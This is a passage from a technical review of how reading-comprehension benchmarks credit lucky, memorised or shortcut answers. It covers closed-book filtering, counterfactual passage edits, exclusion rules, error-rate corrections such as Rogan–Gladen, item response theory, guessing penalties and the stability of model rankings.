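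| Reason | Example | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | Whether the United States will have a total eclipse this year | Chance hit |
| Few options | Which of two bands has more members | Chance hit |
| Missing link | The text names Mickey Mouse's voice actor but doesn't say that a certain game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series | Reading plus inference |
| Missing fact | The text lists actresses but not the roles they played in a sitcom | Reading plus memory |
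| Very long chain | Counting cyclists who won three races in one year, from scattered lists | Reading |
| Ambiguous question | The spouse of "a cast member" of a film with a large cast | Chance hit |
| Rater error | Sufficient text labelled insufficient, or a wrong answer marked right | No luck involved |
| Answer known already | A question the model also gets right without any text | Memory hit |

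They do not give a share for each type. They believe that knowledge from training explains most of the correct answers, but report that many remain after they remove the questions a model answers closed-book. Both can be true if a model often recalls an answer only when it is given the text, as in the sitcom example. The closed-book test may also have missed many questions that a model could answer from memory. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no text and only 18.6% when it had some.

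The rater is probably a larger source of error than its 93% accuracy suggests. That accuracy was measured on 115 labelled cases from four datasets other than MuSiQue. The rater labelled 55.4% of the MuSiQue cases insufficient, although MuSiQue supplies the paragraphs that are meant to support each answer. Truncation doesn't explain this, since raising the limit from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens made almost no difference. If the rater often failed to connect facts across MuSiQue's paragraphs, many answers in the "insufficient" group were ordinary correct answers.

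### Dropping the questions that models can guess

The simplest remedy is to run the closed-book test first and discard the questions that models get right. Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026) did this in *RECON* for a benchmark of 1,604 questions about 24 long case files on crime, medicine and finance. They gave three models (GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each question without the file, allowed them to decline, and dropped the question if at least two answered correctly. This removed 190 questions (11.8%) and left 1,414.

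The researchers call this a contamination filter, but the case files are synthetic, so the models can't have remembered them. They must have guessed, with or without help from the wording. About a quarter of the questions were multiple choice with six options and one right answer. If all three models guessed blindly and independently on such a question, the chance of at least two right answers would be

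3 × (1/6)² × (5/6) + (1/6)³ = 16/216, or 7.4%.

That would account for about 29 of the 190 removed questions. Most of the others probably had wording or options that pointed several models towards the same answer. An ordering question, for instance, lists the events to arrange, and some events have a natural order.

The filter leaves some guessable questions in. On the 1,414 that remained, the three models still had a closed-book accuracy of 5.7%, while the best system with access to the narrated case files reached 22.4%. Moharir and colleagues point out that the 5.7% is biased downward, because these are by definition the questions that the same three models mostly failed. A fourth model might guess more of them. (The next section takes up how the choice of filtering models affects scores.)

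Filters also go out of date when the passages are real. MuSiQue screened its questions in 2021, but GPT-4o later correctly answered 27% of the MuSiQue questions in Fang and colleagues' test without a passage. Repeating the filter with stronger models would remove more questions each time, and those left would increasingly concern obscure facts. SCOP's filter already removed most of its candidate questions.

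### Telling chance from memory

A closed-book score includes both lucky guesses and answers the model remembers, and the remedy depends on which is more common. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tries to separate them for MADQA, a benchmark of questions about 800 PDF documents. Its prompt requires the model to answer every question, instead of allowing it to decline, and to pick randomly on yes-or-no questions.

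Without seeing a document, six models answered an average of 11.2% of the test questions correctly, ranging from 9.1% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 15.2% (GPT-5). The researchers then sorted the correct guesses by whether the question was yes-or-no, named two options, or was open. Of GPT-5's 75 correct guesses, 19 were on yes-or-no questions, 15 on two-option questions and 41 on open questions. On average, the researchers attribute correct guesses on about 3% of the test questions to chance and those on the remaining 8% to memory. Counting only correct guesses on open questions as memory gives a stricter figure of 5.1%.

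The chance estimate is probably too low. It counts as lucky half of the two-way questions that each model got right, which for GPT-5 is 17 of 34, or 3.4% of the test. But blind guesses between two options are wrong as often as they are right, so the number of wrong answers is a better estimate of the number of lucky ones. If the test had 60 two-way questions, GPT-5 would have got 26 wrong, so about 26 of its 34 right answers would be lucky and 8 known. The published method underestimates the number of lucky answers unless a model gets at least two thirds of these questions right.

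The stricter figure avoids this problem, but it counts every correct open answer as recalled from memory. Some of GPT-5's correct answers do look like recall, such as the year a restaurant called Chicken Annie's opened. But GPT-5 also answered that MOTCA, an Afghan ministry, stands for Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, which a model could partly work out from the letters.

### Making the remembered answer wrong

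A tester can also change the passage so that the remembered answer is no longer correct, instead of discarding the question. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated this for answers that are people, dates, numbers, organisations or places. Their program replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type, which becomes the correct one. In their example, the question is whom the US fought in the First World War. The program changes the passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answers "Germany".

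They looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly before the change. If p_o is the share of these for which it keeps the original answer, and p_s the share for which it gives the substitute, the memorization ratio is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

Suppose a model keeps the original answer to 20 of 100 questions, gives the substitute for 50 and says something else for 30. Its ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or 29%. The ratio excludes the other 30 answers, although the model failed to follow the passage in those cases too.

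The researchers trained T5, a Google model that writes its answers, on Natural Questions. The ratio was 27.1% on development questions whose answers also occurred in the training set and 1.5% on the others. Much of this memory therefore came from training for the task itself. On questions with answers from the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest version of T5 to at least 50% for the largest, which has 11 billion parameters. The ratio was negligible for a span model based on RoBERTa, which is almost guaranteed because the original answer is no longer in the passage for the model to select. The span model still chose some third answer at least 15% of the time.

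A model can fail on an edited passage for reasons other than memory. When people checked samples, the substituted answer was the natural one in 82% of cases, compared with 91% for the original passages. The researchers also tried replacing an answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". This did not contradict what the model had learned, but the model still gave a different answer at least 15% of the time. Substitution can also produce passages that a reader who knows some history has good reason to doubt, such as one about a war between the United States and Taiwan in 1917.

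A low ratio is ambiguous too, because a model may never have known the original answer, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out. Training can also lower the ratio. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that a model trained to read several retrieved passages at once seldom reverted to the old answer, with ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA when retrieval was reliable. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to T5's training data, the ratio on familiar questions fell from 27.1% to 1.9%, and exact match on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%.

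*LastingBench* applies the idea to whole benchmarks for large language models. It first uses DeepSeek-R1 to look for leaks, and flags a question if the model does any of the following:

- answers it correctly without the passages
- fails when the question has different wording but the same meaning
- gives the old answer when the question has a contradictory meaning

For each flagged question, DeepSeek-R1 then generates reasoning that leads to the answer, and a search program uses that reasoning to find the supporting evidence. A language model writes several versions of the evidence that contradict the original, and the program keeps one. Fang and colleagues used this method to rewrite 71% of the entries in HotpotQA, 61% in MuSiQue and 81% in 2WikiMultihopQA.

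These shares are not rates of memorization. Only the first test removes the passages. A model that fails on new wording may just be unstable, and some models did better with the new wording (Phi-4 gained 17 points on 2WikiMultihopQA). A model that gives the old answer to a contradictory question may have matched words in the passage without accounting for the change, as BERT did when "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline".

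After the rewriting, exact match on HotpotQA fell from 69% to 45% for GPT-4o, from 72% to 42% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 60% to 33% for Claude 3 Haiku. The whole drop should not be attributed to memory. In a simpler version, a language model picked a random alternative answer and rewrote the evidence to fit, which is enough to make the remembered answer wrong. On that version, GPT-4o scored 49%, DeepSeek-V3 50% and Claude 3 Haiku 43%. The lower scores on the contradictory versions may mean that stronger conflicts push models back to memory, or that the passages had become absurd, as in one rewrite that changes Dubai to Mars.

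On MuSiQue, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 23% to 33% and Qwen3-8B's from 28% to 33%. Removing useful memories can't raise a score, so the rewriting must also have made some questions easier, perhaps by stating the new evidence more plainly than the old.

### Knowing the answer and reading the passage

A model may know an answer and also read it in the passage. Closed-book filtering removes the question even if the model also read the answer in the passage, so it discards some evidence of good reading. In the T5 experiments, even on questions whose answers the model had seen in training, it gave the substitute answer in the passage more often than the original, so it was following the passage on many of these questions.

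Prior knowledge may also help a model read a passage. When given SQuAD's own passages, the best nanochat models scored 72.1% exact match on questions whose answers were in their training text and 61.0% on the rest. Gu and colleagues conclude that memory complements the passage. But the gap shrinks to about four points when a language model judges the answers, which suggests that much of it comes from wording. Answers whose exact string appears nowhere in the retrieved documents are more likely to be long or unusual phrases, which are hard to match exactly.

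Familiarity with the passage itself is harder to filter out. Wu and colleagues used Wikipedia's edit histories to collect other versions of the passages in six benchmarks. They checked that the extractive answers were still there and measured how similar each version was to the text in a model's training data. They also excluded questions that the model answered correctly without the passage. Accuracy still generally fell as the passages became less familiar. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's accuracy dropped from 71.1% on the most similar passages to 12.5% on the least similar. People's accuracy did not consistently fall, so the edits had not simply made the questions unanswerable.

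The model scored 12.5% on yes-or-no questions, far below the 50% expected from coin tossing, probably because of the filter. The filter had removed every question the model answered correctly closed-book, so if the model ignored the passage and repeated its earlier answers, it would get all the remaining questions wrong. The low score therefore suggests that the model repeated those answers when the text was unfamiliar. The same could happen on SQuAD 2.0, where "unanswerable" is an available default and the score also fell steeply. The score fell much less on HotpotQA, where there is usually no such default.

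Changing the model instead of the benchmark would avoid some of these difficulties. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymized text, so that they learn language but few facts about named people and places. Their closed-book accuracy on SQuAD was between 0.4% and 1.9%, compared with 11% to 40% for models of the same designs trained on ordinary text. A correct answer from such a model is unlikely to come from memory, but it could still come from a shortcut. It also doesn't show how an ordinary model would reach the same answer.

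## How flagged answers are taken out of a score

A detection test flags correct answers that are probably spurious. An evaluator then excludes the flagged answers by a stated rule, and the model's remaining score is its filtered accuracy. The choice of rule can matter as much as the test, because different rules applied to the same flags can change which of two models scores higher.

### Three exclusion rules

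Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 850 right, and a test flags 200 of those answers. Model B gets 820 right, with 100 flagged. The evaluator can count flagged answers as wrong, drop each model's flagged questions from that model's score, or drop the same set of questions for both models.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | 850/1,000 = 85.0% | 820/1,000 = 82.0% |
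| Count flagged answers as wrong | 650/1,000 = 65.0% | 720/1,000 = 72.0% |
| Drop each model's own flagged questions | 650/800 = 81.25% | 720/900 = 80.0% |
| Drop a common set for both | Depends on the overlap | Depends on the overlap |

B leads by seven points if flagged answers count as wrong, and A leads by about one point if each model's flagged questions are dropped. The two rules correspond to different assumptions about how the models would have done without luck. Let q be the share of a model's flagged questions that it could have answered soundly. A's accuracy would then be (650 + 200q)/1,000 and B's (720 + 100q)/1,000. Counting flagged answers as wrong sets q to zero. Dropping them is equivalent to assuming that a model would have done as well on them as on its other questions, which makes q 81.25% for A and 80% for B. If q is the same for both models, A leads only when q is above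 70%.

For chance hits, q should be near zero, so it seems fair to count the answers as wrong, as TREC's strict score did with unsupported answers. For memory hits, q could have any value, so dropping the questions makes more sense. The right treatment is less clear for shortcut hits, because a cue often works on easy questions that the model might have answered anyway.

Dropping questions separately for each model also means that the models are scored on different questions. A's remaining 800 questions might be easier than B's 900. Scoring both models on a common set avoids this, but the totals above are not enough to calculate those scores. The evaluator needs to know, for each question, whether each model was right and whether the test flagged its answer.

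Suppose B's 100 flagged questions are all among A's 200. Dropping those 200 leaves 800 questions, and A still scores 81.25%. B loses its 100 flagged answers, plus any correct answers it gave to the other 100 dropped questions. Its score ranges from 77.5% (620/800) if it got all of those other 100 right to 90% (720/800) if it got none right, and it ties with A if it got 70 right. If no question is flagged for both models, 300 questions drop out, and A could score anywhere from 78.6% to 92.9% and B from 74.3% to 100%.

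A common set built from the compared models' flags also changes whenever someone adds a model to the comparison, so a flaw in model C could change model A's published score. Closed-book filters can avoid this by fixing the set beforehand.

### Selection bias

Choosing test questions because one model got them wrong automatically lowers that model's score. Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both are right on 700, each is right alone on another 100, and both are wrong on the last 100. If an evaluator removes every question the first model got right, 200 questions remain. The first model scores 0% on them and the second scores 50%. Filtering with the second model reverses these scores, although the two models are equally accurate on the full set. Sugawara and colleagues' hard subset puts BiDAF at a similar but smaller disadvantage.

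Retraining the model does not remove the bias. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests 18 pretrained models on two sentence-pair datasets and two multiple-choice datasets. Its filter, AFLite, takes one model's internal vector for each example and trains many simple classifiers on random samples of the training data. It removes the test examples that most of these classifiers get right, then repeats the process.

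The models that Phang and colleagues scored came from separate training runs, so no model was tested on questions chosen because that same copy had got them wrong. All but the weakest models still fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model as they did. None rose, as some would have if the changes were random noise.

The rankings also changed with the choice of filtering model, even among models unrelated to it. Some of this is probably noise. On MNLI, one of the sentence-pair datasets, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. When scores are that close together, a few examples can change the order.

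There is weaker evidence of the same bias in AdversarialQA, a dataset in SQuAD's format whose writers designed each question to fool a particular model. The questions were harder for every model tested, and seemed slightly harder still for the model they were written to fool. But only two of the targeted models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, were tested.

The simplest remedy is to filter with models that aren't in the comparison. The filtering models also shouldn't be close relatives of the compared models, such as ones fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several filtering models, so that no single model bears most of the penalty. An evaluator could also select questions without a model, using a fixed rule such as the number of dates in the passage when the question asks "when".

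They also found that stronger filtering models left more examples on which human annotators had disagreed about the right answer, a problem that combining filters would not solve. Such examples may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, so a filter meant to remove lucky guesses can leave a test with a higher share of bad labels.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Every detection test misses some spurious answers and flags some sound ones. Let p be the true share of a model's correct answers that are spurious, and r the share that the detector flags. Sensitivity, s, is the chance that the detector flags a spurious answer, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that it flags a sound one. The flagged answers come from both groups:

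r = s·p + f·(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (r − f) / (s − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

For model A, the detector flagged 200 of 850 correct answers, so r is 23.5%. Suppose its sensitivity is 80% and its false-alarm rate 10%. Then

p = (0.235 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.193,

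so about 164 of A's correct answers are spurious, not 200. For B, r is 12.2% and p is only 3.1%, or about 26 answers. Counting these estimated numbers as wrong gives A 68.6% and B 79.4%, so B's lead grows from 7 points to almost 11. Most of B's flags were false alarms, because a 10% false-alarm rate applied to nearly 800 sound answers produces about 79 flags. The formula estimates only how many answers are spurious, not which ones, so it can't tell an evaluator which questions to drop.

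The estimate can be very uncertain when spurious answers are rare. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a medical example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. With a sensitivity of 94.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.1%, the corrected figure is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. Checking only a few dozen answers by hand would leave B's 3.1% similarly uncertain.

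If s equals f, the detector flags sound and spurious answers equally often, and the formula divides by zero. As s and f get closer, the standard error grows in proportion to 1/(s − f). If r is below f, the estimated share is negative, so unless sampling error explains the result, the assumed error rates can't be right. B's estimate would be negative if the false-alarm rate were 15%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual way to find a detector's error rates, which is to compare its verdicts with the truth on a separate labelled sample. Such a sample is hard to get for lucky guesses because nobody can see directly how a model reached its answer. A partial solution is to test the detector on a model that can only take a shortcut, such as one that reads a single paragraph for a multi-step question. This measures how often the detector catches that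 kind of shortcut, but not how often it wrongly flags answers from a model that reads well.

Most recent work on the formula concerns language models that judge whether answers are right, which people can at least check for themselves. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the correction with a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The judge's uncorrected score is too high when a model's true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

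A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it marks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a gap between sensitivity and false-alarm rate of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using one set of error rates for both models can make the correction worse than no correction. In one of the two subjects tested, doing so produced a confident estimate that the wrong model was ahead.

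The same thing could happen to A and B. Suppose the detector's false-alarm rate is really 20% on A's answers, perhaps because A writes in a style that the detector handles badly, and 10% on B's. The formula then gives A only 50 spurious answers, and A leads 80.0% to 79.4%. Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model before deciding whether to share them, but this uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

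### Subtracting the expected number of guesses

An older correction needs no flags. It assumes that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, succeeding with probability g. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)g, so

k = (a − g) / (1 − g).

If a model's accuracy is 80% and g is 1.3%, the success rate of Rajpurkar and colleagues' random guesser, the corrected score is 0.787/0.987, or 79.7%. If g is one third, as when a passage has three dates and the model picks one at random, the corrected score is 70%. On 1,000 questions, this would mean that the model guessed 300 times and got 200 wrong and 100 right by luck.

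No single value of g fits all the questions, because the number of plausible candidates varies. The formula also assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses, although a model that partly understands the passage can narrow the candidates. If g is the same for every model, the correction cannot change their ranking, because it subtracts the same amount from each score and divides by the same amount.

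Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, gives each question its own guessing rate. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, model the probability that a system with ability θ answers question j correctly as

pⱼ(θ) = γⱼ + (1 − γⱼ) / (1 + exp(−αⱼ(θ − βⱼ))).

Here βⱼ is the question's difficulty, the ability level at which the curve is steepest. The discrimination αⱼ sets the steepness at that point, and so how well the question separates weaker systems from stronger ones. The guessing parameter γⱼ is the curve's lower limit, the chance that an arbitrarily weak system gets the question right. Inverting the classical correction gives a formula of the same shape, with (1 − g)k in place of the fraction after the plus sign.

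Vania and colleagues fitted this model to 29 datasets, using 18 language models at five stages of training each, which gave 90 responses per question. The weakest models were trained on only a million words of text. About 56% of BoolQ's yes-or-no questions had a guessing parameter above 0.5. Guessing parameters were generally low in the span-selection datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA. The researchers attribute this to the large number of possible answers.

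Guessing parameters can be low even when models often find answers through shortcuts, because a model has to learn a shortcut before it can use it. A very weak model hasn't learned that "when" calls for a date, so the cue doesn't help it and the guessing parameter stays low. As models learn to choose a date near the question's words, their accuracy rises, and the formula counts that rise as ability. It would count gains from learning to read properly in the same way. The method can therefore measure blind luck but can't distinguish shortcuts from reading. Vania and colleagues warn that span selection may separate strong models from weak ones without being the best test of understanding.

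### Repeated trials

Repeated trials can also be used for scoring, by giving a model credit for a question only when it answers correctly every time. Averaging the runs would not remove lucky guesses, because a model picking at random among three candidates would still average one third.

*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* applies the strict rule to 1,273 medical exam questions with five options each. It makes 26 altered versions of each question by reordering the options, pairing the right option with one wrong option, or adding "none of the above". Every version includes the right option.

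| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Right on every version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 73% |
| MedLlama3 | 74% | 18% |
| BioMedical Llama3 | 73% | 31% |
| BioMistral | 38% | 11% |

MedLlama3 and BioMedical Llama3 swap second and third place. MedLlama3's fall from 74% to 18% doesn't mean that three quarters of its correct answers were guesses. A model with a 95% chance of being right on each of 26 independent versions would get all of them right only 26% of the time, and a model can also fail because it handles the new format poorly. The researchers also calculate scores at lower thresholds. When the rule requires at least 80% of the versions to be right, MedLlama3 scores 49%, which a model guessing blindly would be very unlikely to reach.

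The results are for multiple-choice questions. An extractive question has no options to shuffle, so an evaluator would have to reword the question or reorder the passage's sentences. These changes remove shortcut and memory hits only if they happen to break the cue the model relied on or contradict what it memorized.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Another approach is to make guessing less attractive from the start. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models keep guessing partly because developers optimize them for benchmarks that reward it. Of ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The proposed remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and to score the response as follows:

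- 1 point for a right answer
- 0 points for "I don't know"
- a loss of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer

A correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold. If a model has probability c of being right, its expected score from answering is c − (1 − c)·t/(1 − t), which is positive only if c is greater than t. The penalty is one point at t = 0.5, three at t = 0.75 (the paper prints two), and nine at t = 0.9. The instructions must state the threshold because the best policy depends on it. Several national exams have used such penalties, including the American SAT in earlier years.

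If t equals the guessing rate g, a model that answers every question gets an average score of (a − g)/(1 − g), which is the classical correction for guessing. Applying the penalty afterwards therefore can't change the ranking of models that always answer, as they must on SQuAD 1.1. A penalty helps only if models can abstain and are given the scoring rule.

The penalty also works only on guesses made with low confidence. It would not have prevented BERT's answer to Welbl and colleagues' "Robert Oppenheimer" question, which BERT gave with 99% confidence. The penalty reduces the incentive to guess, but guesses that turn out right still earn points.

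### Right answers marked wrong

All these corrections lower scores, but a scorer can also wrongly reject good answers. The low correlation Ho and colleagues found between exact match and human verdicts has a large effect on individual models' scores. The table shows their results for five models on about 1,100 HotpotQA questions. The last column shows the results after the language model Qwen 2.5 72B rechecked the answers that exact match had rejected.

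| Model | Exact match | After the judge's recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.8% | 75.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.1% | 84.6% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 41.2% | 82.4% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 38.4% | 91.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.4% | 88.7% |

Mixtral rises from last to third, and Qwen 2 72B overtakes Gemma. These models often reply in full sentences, such as "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made" when the stored answer is "2". A Llama judge also ranked Qwen 2 72B first among these five, so a judge's preference for its own model family is unlikely to explain Qwen's ranking.

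The judge also makes errors. Its correlation with human judgments was only 0.35 for occupations. When the stored answer was "actor", for instance, it accepted a reply listing five film and music professions, which the human annotator had rejected. Stored answers can also be wrong. Ho and colleagues drew 200 questions from four datasets for their human check and discarded 39 because the stored answer was incorrect.

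Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave leading models 250 questions from each of three reading benchmarks and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected a few stored answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or too open-ended to mark. An example from SQuAD 2.0 is "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

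| Benchmark | Questions removed | Stored answers corrected | Share of model errors blamed on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 66 | 6 | 91% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 86 | 4 | 82% |
| DROP | 41 | 6 | 77% |

On SQuAD 2.0, the average number of errors per model fell 82%, from 56.2 on the original 250 questions to 9.9 on the 164 that remained. Differences in wording don't explain the drop, because GPT-4o had already accepted equivalent answers in the original count. But removing a third of the questions at random would also have removed about a third of the errors, so the 82% probably overstates the share of errors caused by the benchmark.

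This cleaning procedure has a selection bias that tends to raise scores. Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions that some model had failed, and they acknowledge that they could have missed bad questions on which every model matched the stored answer. Some of those matches may be lucky. If an ambiguous question has two reasonable answers and the benchmark stores only one, a model can get the point by happening to read the question as its author did.

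Correcting only for luck will therefore underrate the models, and correcting only for faulty marking will overrate them. The order of the two steps also matters. Suppose a judge finds that 60 of model A's 150 "wrong" answers were right. Nobody has yet tested those 60 for luck, and if the detector flags them at the same rate as A's other correct answers, it will flag about 14.

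## What corrected scores do to comparisons between models

Spurious correct answers raise every model's score, but they reverse the order of two models only if one gains enough more from them than the other. Take models A and B from the previous section, which score 85% and 82%, and count spurious answers as wrong. If p_A and p_B are the shares of each model's correct answers that are spurious, B overtakes A when

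85 × (1 − p_A) < 82 × (1 − p_B).

If 10% of B's correct answers are spurious, A keeps its lead until its own share passes 13.2%. If the two shares are equal, A stays ahead however high they are. A benchmark can therefore contain many lucky answers and still put models in the right order. (Other exclusion rules have other thresholds.)

### Differences between models in their use of cues

To compare how much models depend on a cue, Mikula and colleagues split SQuAD's development questions into two groups according to the cue and measured the gap in exact match between them. They did this for seven cues, in four steps:

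1. A program gives each question a number for the cue, such as how many words separate the answer from the nearest question word.
2. A threshold divides the questions into two groups. For distance, the threshold is seven words, and 1,651 of the 10,570 questions fall into the group that BERT finds harder.
3. The program draws 800 questions at random from each group, records the model's exact match, and repeats this 100 times. This is bootstrapping, and it shows how far a score would move with a different sample of questions.
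4. For each group, the program finds the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The gap is the bottom of the better group's range minus the top of the worse group's range, or zero if the ranges overlap.

This rule is cautious. If a model scores 85% on one group and 75% on the other, the ranges extend about 2.5 and 3 points either way, so the reported gap is the 4.5 points between the ranges instead of the full 10. A gap of zero therefore doesn't show that a model ignores the cue. A gap can also arise because some questions are harder for everyone, so the researchers calculated the gaps for SQuAD's human annotators as well.

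Among models trained on SQuAD, BERT-base had the largest gaps. RoBERTa-base, which was trained on much more text, had smaller ones, and moving from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large reduced the average gap by another 1.2 points. Flan-T5, trained on more than 1,800 tasks including SQuAD, came close to the human level. T0, a similar model not trained on SQuAD, had larger gaps than the models trained on it. T0 can't have learned the cues from SQuAD's training questions, so either it learned them elsewhere or it did worse on the harder groups simply because they are harder.

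The comparison is somewhat unfair to BERT-base, because the researchers chose each threshold to maximize that model's gap and then applied it to the others. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two sizes of RoBERTa, and that comparison fits the earlier finding that, by one of two measures, larger models depended more on the right words. If stronger models do rely less on cues, removing shortcut hits should widen their lead over weaker ones.

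### Debiasing and scores on other datasets

Mikula and colleagues then tried three ways of training BERT-base to rely less on a cue. Resampling repeats questions from the harder group until the groups are the same size. LearnedMixin trains the model alongside a second one that has learned the cue, much as Ko and colleagues did for answers in the first sentence. Confidence regularization trains the model to imitate an ordinary BERT, but with less confidence on questions that can be answered using the cue.

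The researchers applied each method to six cues separately and tested the resulting models on three other datasets. The table gives the F1 of ordinary BERT-base, then the average change in points over the six cues.

| Training | AdversarialQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (F1) | 29.8 | 67.8 | 46.1 |
| Resampling | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| LearnedMixin | −0.2 | −13.9 | −1.9 |
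| Confidence regularization | −0.2 | +5.9 | +1.3 |

Resampling was the only method that reduced the gap for every cue, but it didn't improve scores on the other datasets. LearnedMixin reduced the gaps most on average, but often lowered accuracy on SQuAD too. Confidence regularization did improve scores on other datasets, mainly Natural Questions, but not always by weakening the cue. When aimed at the distance cue, it raised F1 on Natural Questions by 7.5 points but widened the distance gap on SQuAD by 1.1. The researchers trained each version only once, so small differences may be noise, but a better score on another dataset is poor evidence that a model has stopped using a cue.

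One reason is that the datasets share cues. RoBERTa-large models trained on other datasets showed the same gaps when tested on SQuAD. The one trained on TriviaQA had a larger gap than the SQuAD model for every cue. Only training on AdversarialQA, whose question writers tried to fool a model, reduced all the gaps that exceeded the human level.

### New questions for old models

The best evidence that SQuAD's rankings are stable comes from *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020). The researchers followed SQuAD's original procedure to build four new test sets from Wikipedia, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They ran more than 100 unchanged models from the SQuAD leaderboard on these sets.

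A linear function of the original scores predicted the new ones well. R², the share of the variation in the new scores that the function accounts for, was 0.99 for Wikipedia, 0.97 for the New York Times, 0.90 for Reddit and 0.89 for Amazon. The table shows F1 in percent for some of the models, with each model's rank on the original test followed by its rank on the new one. The original ranks differ between the two comparisons because the comparisons don't include exactly the same models.

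| Model | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Gap | Rank | Amazon | Gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 2.7 | 1 → 1 | 81.7 | 13.4 | 1 → 5 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 2.7 | 2 → 4 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 2 → 2 |
| Tuned BERT-1seq Large | 93.3 | 91.0 | 2.3 | 6 → 7 | 82.5 | 10.8 | 6 → 4 |
| BERT-Large Baseline | 92.7 | 90.8 | 1.9 | 8 → 9 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 8 → 8 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 2.1 | 42 → 45 | 69.2 | 16.7 | 45 → 43 |
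| Jenga | 82.8 | 80.1 | 2.7 | 62 → 71 | 64.1 | 18.7 | 67 → 65 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 0.7 | 85 → 88 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 93 → 95 |

These are scores on new questions, not filtered scores. Miller and colleagues tested whether years of competition had produced models that merely suited one test set, and found no sign of it. This rules out one kind of luck, since a model that reached the top because it happened to suit the old test questions would have ranked lower on new ones.

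It does not rule out shortcuts. Crowdworkers wrote the new questions with the same instructions and interface, so a cue that worked on the old questions probably works on the new ones.

Models lost an average of 17.4 points on the Amazon data, while people lost 3.0. Each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.36 extra points on Amazon, so weaker models lost the most. This widened the gaps between models more than it changed their order. Differences in answer type, grammar and required reasoning explained little of the drop.

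A model can also change rank for reasons unrelated to luck. On the New York Times questions, XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 but 40 points of exact match, far more than XLNet-123 did. This suggests that XLNet often found roughly the right words but got the answer's boundaries wrong.

### Agreement between benchmarks

In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained and tested 20 modeling methods published between 2016 and 2020 separately on each of 32 benchmarks, then compared the resulting rankings.

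Their measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, counts the pairs of methods that two benchmarks put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. SQuAD's τ was 0.94 with QAMR (a set of short crowdsourced questions), 0.92 with HotpotQA, 0.87 with NewsQA, 0.84 with Natural Questions and 0.77 with DROP. Twenty methods make 190 pairs, so, ignoring ties, about 6 pairs change order between SQuAD and QAMR and about 22 between SQuAD and DROP.

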